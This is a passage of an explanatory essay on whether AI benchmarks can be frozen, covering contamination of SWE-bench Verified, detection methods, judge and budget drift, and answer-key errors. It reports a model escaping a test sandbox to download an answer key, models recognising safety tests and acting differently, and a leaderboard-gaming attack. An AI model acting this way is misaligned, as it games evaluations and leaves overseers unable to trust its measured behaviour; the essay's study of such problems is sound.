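The evidence doesn't support that suspicion. In early September, weeks before Kimi's release, Artificial Analysis wrote that it had been planning and building parts of version 5 for months. But the firm could have avoided much of the suspicion by publicly committing to the date and the new weights before anyone knew how Kimi would score.

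Companies can use advance notice to train their models for the new tests. Maintainers can reduce this problem by announcing the date, the subjects and the rules for dropping questions while keeping the questions secret. NAEP's governing board publishes its schedule years ahead, but the cuts of 2025 showed that a schedule is a weak guarantee when the organisation that sets it depends on outside funding.

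Archives let readers check what changed. Artificial Analysis publishes a version history going back to January 2024 and has kept descriptions of many tests it no longer uses. Terminal-Bench ties each leaderboard to a particular version. People who reuse the scores can also record the version, as Raschka does in a gallery of model designs.

Running both versions of a benchmark for a period is more informative than only archiving the old one, because the same models take both. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it found that models scored 2 points lower on average, but the median drop was only 0.6 points. A few models must have fallen much further than the rest, which the average alone would have hidden. The firm also kept running one test, IFBench, on new models after removing it from the index in June. When NOAA revised its carbon dioxide scale, it went further and supported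 the old scale until the end of 2022.

Outside review gives some protection when the maintainers' judgement is in doubt. The panel on NAEP's reading results included a member who rejected its main conclusion, and the public learned of the dissent. This kind of scrutiny becomes harder as more AI benchmark questions are kept private. If a firm removes a private question as "ambiguous", outsiders cannot tell whether it was or whether the firm disliked the results. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each AILuminate prompt, when, by what method and why it was included. An independent reviewer with access to those records and the prompts could check the maintainers' decisions without publishing the test.

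## Does a fixed test still measure the same thing after models have learned it?

The most serious objection to the comparison with chemistry is that models, unlike wastewater samples, can learn the test. AI developers know the popular benchmarks and want good scores on them, and the text they train models on may contain the questions and answers.

Chemists would call this a problem of specificity. A coding benchmark has poor specificity if its score depends on memory of the answers as well as on coding skill. Its specificity may have been good in its first year and worse since, because the models have changed. Evaluators should recheck a frozen benchmark on each new generation of models, just as EPA made laboratories try a modified method on different types of wastewater.

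### Four ways to learn a test

The simplest way for a model to learn a test is to copy it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which introduces a tool for searching very large collections of web text, gives four reasons why benchmark items appear in that text. Some benchmarks take their questions from the internet, other benchmarks and online quizzes borrow items, blogs and papers print items as examples, and a few items match online text by coincidence. Most of these items appeared with both question and answer.

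A developer can also train a model on material that resembles the test. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that the model can then pick up statistical regularities in the benchmark's problems and score higher without reasoning any better in general. Such training is harder to condemn than copying, because practice on similar problems can also teach the skill. The score misleads only if the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks.

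Selection can distort scores even if no item leaks and nobody writes practice problems. Developers try many versions of a model and keep those that score well, including some that were lucky with these particular items. Over enough rounds, these chance gains in score accumulate.

Finally, a model can gain an advantage while it takes the test. An agent may find the answers. *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 got out of a cybersecurity test environment and downloaded the answer key. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

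No single precaution prevents all of these problems. Keeping the test items secret prevents copying, but developers can still select models by their scores. An agent without internet access can't look up answers online, though it may still recognise the test.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a popular test that models have learned. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its own fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed the faulty ones they found. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

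OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, many of the hidden tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. For example, one task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

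The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones o3 found hard, and faulty tasks are bound to be common among those. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%, and a model that failed every faulty task could score at most 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

The second reason is that models have been exposed to the tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the reference repair and had up to 15 turns to get details from the other model. A judge model graded how much the answers revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair from a fragment of one issue report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted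 a programmer's comment word for word. When given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the report and the repair, including line numbers.

Each fault makes the other worse, because when a test demands a detail that the task doesn't mention, a model can hardly pass by skill but can pass by memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of when the project had introduced it. Since the leading models could already solve most of the sound tasks, further gains came increasingly from flawed tasks like this one.

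OpenAI showed that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many, or how many points this added to their scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts made a broader estimate. They revealed each issue report to a model bit by bit and checked whether it produced details it had not yet been given. Every model they tested recalled something specific on more than 65% of tasks, and part of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18%.

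Some apparent recall is good guesswork, though. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Only the difference between these rates is evidence of exposure, so the 65% is probably too high.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but others still use the old test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still describes Epoch's own runs on 484 of its 500 tasks. Anthropic also used the benchmark for Claude Opus 4.7, but screened it for tasks the model seemed to have memorised and excluded them from its headline score, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

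### How evaluators detect contamination

The most direct evidence that a model has learned a test is that it writes out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a search for this behaviour in four base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer.

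Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K. After one HumanEval problem, it continued with the next four in order and reproduced a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek's base model leaked 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

The signs are subtler in finished agents. In the same study, the researchers repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one task. When asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the tests enforce, though the instructions gave none.

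A model might get standard choir ranges right from general knowledge, so that example is suggestive at best. Schaeffer and Räuker's other result is harder to explain that way. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the rule.

If the training text is public, evaluators can simply search it. Most companies keep theirs secret, so Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, infer exposure in two steps. They first ask whether a model trained on a particular software project. They show it the beginnings of code snippets that recur in the project but whose endings are rare elsewhere and hard to predict, and count how often it produces the exact ending. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability $P_0$, the chance of at least $k$ successes in $n$ attempts is

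$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

For Python projects, the best value of $P_0$ was about 0.08. A model that had not seen the project would therefore complete about four snippets in 50 on average. If it completed ten, $p$ would be about 0.006, which is strong evidence that the project was in its training text. (The formula assumes that the snippets are independent, which is only roughly true within one project.)

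The second step is to check whether the repair was still in the project's code when the company stopped collecting training text. If so, the model was probably trained on it. On three models with known training data, the method scored around 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Evaluators can also change details of a test that should not affect the score and see whether the score moves, much as chemists add impurities to a sample. Chen and colleagues altered the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the issue reports, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting the passages near the fault, while checking that the program behaved as before. Four models' scores fell by between 6 and 14 points. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the reports made almost no difference. In one task, an agent that had needed 37 actions took 217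 after the changes, mostly to find its way around the code, and then submitted the same repair.

Not all of that loss comes from contamination. A programmer who knows Django, one of the 12 projects, also works faster in it, and this knowledge would help with new Django problems as well as those in the test. Chen and colleagues tried the disguise on 110 tasks newer than one of the models, and that model's score stayed at 17.27%. This suggests the disguise itself doesn't make tasks much harder. But 17.27% is only 19 tasks, too few to rule out a loss of several points.

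None of these methods can rule out contamination. A search for exact text misses paraphrases, and a model that has memorised an item may not reproduce it on request. Comparing a model's repair with the reference can produce both false positives and false negatives, as Wu and colleagues explain. Two programmers may independently write the same short repair, and a model that remembers the idea may write it differently. *SWE Atlas* used this kind of comparison on its own tasks, found little similarity, and acknowledged that this did not rule out contamination.

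Developers can also remove the traces without meaning to. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained models on test items. After further reinforcement learning, every detection method became less accurate, and forgetting did not explain the drop. So although a positive result can be convincing, a negative one only means that a particular search found nothing.

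### The ImageNet replication

A contaminated test can still be useful. After researchers had reused the ImageNet test for years, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new set of images to the same design and ran existing models on it. Scores fell, but the models stayed in largely the same order, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts. A review of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle found that models that did well on the public leaderboard generally also did well on data that the organisers had held back.

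These results mainly concern the selection of models by test score. The ImageNet replication provides little evidence about copying, because image models of that period learned from a separate set of training pictures, whereas language models learn from text scraped from the web, which may include test items.

Even for selection, the reassurance may not extend to newer benchmarks. One explanation for the old results, due to Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly respond to clear new records. A leaderboard that gives away only new records reveals little about its hidden items. But many benchmarks now publish separate scores for several subjects or risks, and a model can set a record on any combination of them. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out how many test items $n$ would keep the best scores accurate after $k$ submissions in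 the worst case:

$$n \propto \begin{cases}\log k & \text{if the number of criteria is fixed}\\ \sqrt{k} & \text{if it is at least a constant times } \log k\end{cases}$$

When the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, its logarithm doubles but its square root grows tenfold. A test with many criteria may need to be far larger to stay reliable after the same amount of use.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real benchmarks. They made thousands of submissions, each answering every question with one of two existing models chosen at random, and then combined the submissions that scored well on the leaderboard. The combined submission ranked first on the reused items but not on held-back ones in 95% of trials with feedback on each task, and in 49% with feedback only on the total. The experiment shows that releasing scores can be enough to make a hidden test unreliable, but not how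 often this happens, because ordinary developers don't behave like this attacker.

### Old items against fresh ones

Research on recent models also finds that scores fall more reliably than rankings change. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares models' scores on competition problems from before and after each model's training data ended. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests two agents on 89 coding tasks and on versions of those tasks with altered requirements or starting code. The table shows both papers' results alongside those of Chen and colleagues.

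| Comparison | Model | Familiar items | Changed or newer items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised projects | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Altered coding tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| Mathematical proofs (average mark) | o3 | 3.02 | 2.59 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.73 | 1.72 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.95 | 1.55 |

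Every score falls, and only GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.1 swap ranks. They were close to begin with, and the new gap of 0.6 points equals three tasks in 500. The gaps between models are less stable than their order. In the proofs study, o3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro tripled from 0.29 to 0.87, although Gemini's newer set had only 29 problems, which may have been harder.

*MathArena* (2025) uses human results to deal with that difficulty. If the best 1% of contestants score lower one year, the exam was presumably harder. After this adjustment, many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than their results on the new 2025 edition would predict. One model, QwQ-Preview-32B, exceeded expectations by about 40%, enough to place it well above its proper rank.

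For SWE-bench Verified, Wu and colleagues removed the tasks that each model had probably seen and recalculated the ten best results. Scores fell by 5% to 12% of their original value, and the order stayed the same apart from ties. But seven of the ten agents used Claude 4 models, which had presumably seen much the same text, so removing it was unlikely to change their order. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which continuously collects new coding tasks, is a better check because it compares different developers' models. DeepSeek's models led the open models on both the new tasks and SWE-bench Verified.

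Wu and colleagues also found that the loss shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for those from 2025, which they attribute to better generalisation. But the remaining tasks are mostly those whose repairs programmers later replaced, and they may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. The loss could therefore also have shrunk because stronger models handle harder tasks better.

The largest change of order is in the study of base models. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average of the four, at 85.2, but fell to last place, at 68.6, when the researchers gave it no credit for leaked items. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because the model might have answered many of those items correctly anyway, so 68.6 is a lower limit on its ability rather than an estimate. On the GSM8K items that it did not write out, its score works out at about 86%, not far below its overall 91%. The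 data do not show whether this is because it is good at school mathematics or because it had seen many of those items as well.

Some changes in ranking also happen without contamination. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduces a new test with both public and held-out tasks. The two sets gave scores 2.7 points apart on average and ranked the 24 entries almost identically, with about 17 of the 276 possible pairs in a different order (Kendall's tau of 0.88). Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, likewise found that changing the items preserves overall rankings but may reorder near-tied models, and they advise against reading much into gaps below one point.

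Two rankings can agree closely overall and still give a buyer the wrong impression of a particular model. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, combines public datasets with internal ones. In question answering, the ranking from public data alone had a correlation of 0.877 with the full ranking, yet models moved by 4.2 places on average. The internal data may have tested different skills, so the models' earlier exposure to the public data may not explain these shifts.

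This pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to freeze a benchmark. A ranking of this year's models stays mostly accurate because they have all had similar chances to learn the test, but a comparison over time depends on absolute scores, and newer models have had more years of exposure. If exposure adds two points to the score of a 2024 model and ten to that of a 2026 model, the frozen test overstates progress by eight points, even if it ranks the 2026 models perfectly.

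### When a model recognises a safety test

A model that has never seen a test's items may still notice that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often do this, and warn that test results lose validity if models then behave differently. Their benchmark uses transcripts from the kinds of evaluation that developers describe in system cards, the safety documents published with new models. It measures how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is.

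Models other than the largest commercial ones can also recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes experiments on 37 open models from seven families, and argues that different benchmarks of test recognition measure only partly related things. A developer's statement that a model is "not evaluation-aware" therefore means little without the name of the test.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests whether models act safely in conversation and when they control a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they mentioned a possible test. But an obviously dangerous instruction might both look like a test and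 make a model more careful, which would produce the same difference even if suspecting a test had no effect.

Suspecting a test can also lead a model to comply when it might otherwise refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, then added, "But the eval probably wants the pour done," and poured. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes.

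A famous old test is probably easier to recognise than a new one, since the training text will contain papers and discussions about it. Suppose a model from 2024 refuses 80% of the prompts in a frozen safety test and its successor refuses 95%. The successor may be safer, or it may be better at recognising the test. Maintainers could measure how well each new model recognises the test and publish the result beside the refusal rate. A sharp rise in recognition would be a reason to distrust the trend in refusals, although measuring it wouldn't correct the score.

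### Freezing a test in secret

If exposure spoils a frozen test, an obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend hiding the questions and answer keys while publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They cite the SAT, an American university entrance exam, as one example to follow. Its publisher keeps the questions in current use secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

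*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, already works roughly this way. Its maintainers publish the method, the results and a few sample items that were never part of the live test. They admit that some exposure remains because they do not currently rotate the items.

Testing a commercial model can expose the test questions, because the evaluator has to send them to the company's servers, where the company could store them. NIST, the US standards agency, avoids this problem in face recognition by testing all vendors' software on the same undisclosed images in a standard environment. Evaluators can do the same with open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines. For the most capable commercial models, they would need the developer to hand over the model or agree to testing in a sealed environment.

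Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can look up the "get_annotation" task and see that its tests are unfair, and both Chen's and Wu's teams relied on public tasks. Truong and colleagues add that a private firm may build a benchmark while selling access or advice to the companies it ranks. Akhtar and colleagues' small sample of private benchmarks suggests that secrecy doesn't stop models from reaching a test's ceiling either. Developers can also still select by score. Maintainers can slow that selection by publishing less detail, but then buyers learn less about where a model fails.

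Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, call both for tests that change to resist contamination and for long-running comparisons on locked versions. Maintainers can get some of the benefits of each by writing twice as many items as the test needs, dividing them at random, publishing half and sealing the rest. Critics can then look for faults in the public half, while the maintainers run the sealed half rarely, on machines they control where possible. At release the two halves should give nearly the same scores, like the public and held-out tasks that differed by 2.7 points. If the gap grows to ten points over the next three years, models have learned the public half, and the maintainers can estimate how much of the rise in its scores to discount.

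## Can every part of an AI test be held fixed?

Maintainers who seal half of a test's items keep those items secret and unchanged, but the items are only one part of the protocol. The prompts, answer keys and marking programs are also files, so maintainers can save exact copies of them. The judge is harder to keep fixed because it is often a commercial model that runs on another company's servers. Maintainers can keep the same computing budget indefinitely, but a limit that was generous for one generation of models may be too tight for the next.

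### Replacing the judge

To find out how much a score depends on the judge, researchers have several judges mark the same answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used four sets of answers that already had reference verdicts. Their judges included four sizes of the model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

On one collection meant to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 model picked the better of two answers 46% of the time, the next size up 62% and the largest 68%. On another, the largest did no better than the smallest (77% against 78%). Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points when choosing between two answers, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Maintainers therefore can't assume that a bigger or newer judge marks better, or that an improvement on one kind of question carries over to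 another.

The more accurate judges were less biased, but the order of the two answers still affected their verdicts. Swapping the order changed the smallest Qwen3's verdict on 32% of pairs and the newest MiniMax's on 14.7%. Majority voting hardly helped. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

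These figures measure how accurate a judge is, not how much a leaderboard changes when the judge is replaced. Two judges that are each right 75% of the time may be wrong about different answers and so favour different models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested rankings directly. Five judges marked the same 4,000 comparisons between nine chatbots, on which people had already voted. The correlation between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 (Kendall's tau). A correlation of 0.89 means that the two rankings put about 95% of the pairs of chatbots in the same order, while 0.17 means about 59%, which is not much better than chance.

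A judge may also favour models from its own family. In *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants go beyond what the user asked for, GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the judge. With judges from Anthropic and Moonshot, Qwen3.5-397B came first, though this comparison used only 50 conversations.

Changing the judge can shift models' scores without changing their ranking much. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, a second judge gave most models lower marks on the questions it judged, but the main ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.91. That would reassure a buyer comparing this year's models, but not someone tracking scores over time.

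The choice of judge matters much less when marking leaves little room for opinion. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used Sonnet 4.6 to re-mark stored answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks. It agreed with the original judge on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. At least some of those tasks ask only for a letter or for "true" or "false". Judges have far more room to disagree about whether a chatbot's reply about self-harm is safe.

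### What can change inside a judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for a piece of work $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\big)$$

The term $z(x)$ stands for the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty. For version $v$ of the judge, the weights $w_v$ set how much each quality counts, $b_v$ is general leniency, and $g_v$ turns the total into a mark on the scale.

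If a new version of the judge changes only $b_v$, it marks everything more leniently or more severely. The order of the work stays the same, and maintainers can convert old marks into new ones. A change in $w_v$ reverses the order of some pairs. Maintainers then have to re-mark everything, because two pieces of work with the same old mark may deserve different new ones, and no conversion can separate them. If $g_v$ becomes flat, the judge gives nearly everything the same mark, and maintainers shouldn't use it.

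Zhang and Yang had three open-weight judges and their successors mark a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same mark, although it wrote comments on each proposal's own faults. The same model could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code. A judge that works well on one benchmark may therefore fail on another, so maintainers need to test a replacement on their own material. Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 marks before the new judge marks anything important.

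A company can also update a model without changing its name. If the updated judge is more lenient, every model tested afterwards scores higher, and readers may mistake the difference for progress. Maintainers can watch for this by having the judge re-mark a fixed batch of answers each time they test a new model, much as NOAA measures two cylinders of known gas every day.

Maintainers should compare the marks answer by answer as well as in total. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 mark the same 500 pairs of answers under different instructions. When it was told to put accuracy first, the share of prompts with a changed outcome was 6.7 percentage points higher than when the run was repeated, but the total score barely moved. A stripped-down set of instructions, which among other changes no longer asked for reasoning, lowered the total by 4.09 points. Some verdicts changed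 even when Yorke repeated a run with the same model version and the temperature at zero, so maintainers need to know the usual variation before they conclude that a company has altered the judge.

When a company withdraws a judge, maintainers can have a new judge re-mark every model's answers if they saved them. If they saved only the scores, they have to start a new record. If the company gives notice, maintainers should have both judges mark the same batch of answers while the old one is still available.

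An open-weight judge avoids the problem, since anyone can store the file and use a hash, a short code computed from its contents, to check that it hasn't changed. But a stored judge still becomes outdated. A judge from 2026 may be unable to evaluate the answers models give in 2036, and may mark a correct but unfamiliar proof as wrong.

### Why a fixed budget can understate newer models

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models far more computing than usual to see how much their scores would rise. They ran the models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks and measured the computing budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts they received feedback on whether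 each answer was right.

For each attempt $i$, the researchers recorded the best mark $s_i$ and the number of tokens $\kappa_i$ that the model had used when it first reached that mark. The average score at a budget of $t$ tokens is then

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 if the model reached its best mark within the budget and 0 if it needed longer. One set of long runs therefore also gives the score at every smaller budget.

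| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because one right answer among many submissions counted as success even if the model couldn't identify it. The scores are therefore closer to what a determined user who can check answers could achieve than to everyday performance.

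On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early as the token budget grew, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Suppose an old model solves 20% of a test within a million tokens and never gets further, while a new model solves 40% within a million and 65% within ten million. A test frozen at a million tokens would show 20 points of progress, and one that allowed ten million would show 45. On four of six benchmarks, though, newer models used fewer tokens than older models on the tasks they could solve. A tight limit mainly hides newer models' ability on harder tasks that older models couldn't do at any budget.

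Chemists make a similar mistake when they apply a method to a type of sample it hasn't been validated for. For example, a method for measuring oil in river water might require shaking the sample with solvent for two minutes. In thick sludge, two minutes may be too short to dissolve all the oil, so a laboratory could follow every step and still report too little.

Evaluators could check for this by running a few of the new models at several times the frozen budget, as EPA made laboratories check each type of wastewater. If a model's score kept rising, the evaluators would publish its score at the frozen budget as a lower limit on its ability. A score that has stopped rising doesn't prove that they have found all of a model's ability, because a different scaffold might raise it again.

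McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide shared range. Maintainers could then freeze a whole curve of scores instead of a single point, and anyone who wanted the old comparison could still find it at the old budget. This would take a lot of computing, because models keep improving on some tasks even at large budgets. All ten models that the institute tested on a set of hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

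According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding the old limit. It then reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so the other models' scores were still from runs under the old limit.

The unit of the budget also affects whether it stays fixed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each of five AI systems \$300 for each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. As prices fall, \$300 will buy more computing, so a limit frozen in dollars becomes looser every year. A limit in tokens isn't entirely constant either, because models divide text into tokens differently. Two runs under the same limit may also use very different amounts of it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, runs that used more computing tended to score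 higher even when the agent and model were the same (a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs). The study doesn't show that the extra computing caused the higher scores, since an agent may keep going longer when it is making progress.

### Should the scaffold stay the same?

Maintainers can store a scaffold's code more easily than a commercial judge, but it is unclear whether they should keep using the same scaffold. OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more compute or a different set of problems. If the scaffold explains part of the gap, a benchmark frozen with a weak one will understate what people can get from a model.

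An old scaffold can also suit some generations of models better than others. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget generally helped older models more, and on FrontierMath it lowered the scores of three of the newer models. A scaffold frozen at ten short attempts would therefore understate the progress from older to newer models.

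The simplest solution is to run each new model twice, once with the frozen scaffold and once with the best one available. The first score can be compared with earlier results, and the second shows what the model can do now. If the gap between the scores grows over the years, the old scaffold is increasingly limiting how well newer models perform.

### Errors in FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro

Maintainers can keep questions and answer keys exactly the same, but doing so also preserves any mistakes in them. FrontierMath is a set of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, each reviewed by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

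The final count was higher still. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addresses errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it removed seven of the 50 problems and corrected another 12.

Fixing errors on this scale can roughly double a good model's score. Epoch AI scores models on the problems it keeps private, and the number of these in Tier 4 fell from 48 to 41. Suppose all 19 faulty problems were private and a model solved 17 of the sound ones. It would score 17 out of 48, or 35%, on the old version. If it also solved the 12 corrected problems, it would score 29 out of 41, or 71%, on the new version, with no change in the model.

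The errors may also have hidden how close Tier 4 was to saturation. On the same assumption, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored 60% on the old version. Three months after the correction, AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

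SWE-Bench Pro, the coding test that OpenAI had recommended when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, had similar problems. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of those tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

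The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the rate at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests demanded details that the instructions didn't mention, and some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Weak tests raise scores and the other faults mostly lower them, so nobody can say in advance whether a correction would raise or lower a particular model's score.

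The best pass rate, 80.3% or 587 tasks, itself suggests that something was wrong. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the best model passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was weak tests. Even if the model passed all of those, it passed at least 36 others in which the tests or instructions were at fault in some other way. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered it from training.

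In both cases AI helped find the errors, and OpenAI notes that better models make such checks easier. A maintainer who freezes a benchmark today should therefore expect to learn of more mistakes in it each year.

### Keeping a known error for the sake of the record

Leaving errors in a frozen test can make progress look smaller than it was. If five questions have wrong keys, a strong model that would otherwise have answered them all correctly loses five marks, while a weak model that couldn't solve them loses none. The argument for leaving errors alone is that every model loses the same marks, so the differences between models are still correct, but this holds only if every model would otherwise have answered those questions correctly.

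Diabetes specialists had a better reason to keep a scale with a known bias, because the bias was steady enough for one equation to describe it. Maintainers can check whether a benchmark's error is that steady by regrading stored answers.

Suppose an old model answered 12 of a test's 20 questions correctly (60%) and a new one answered 15 (75%). The maintainers then discover that the answer key is wrong for three questions.

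| Question | Old key | Corrected key | Old model's answer | New model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| 11 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 17 | 30 | 36 | 24 | 36 |

If $g$ answers become right, $l$ answers become wrong and the test has $n$ questions, the corrected score is

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} + \frac{g-l}{n}$$

The old model gains question 11 and loses question 4, where its wrong answer had matched the key, so it stays at 60%. The new model gains all three questions and rises to 90%. The real gap between the models is therefore 30 points, twice the 15 points measured with the old keys.

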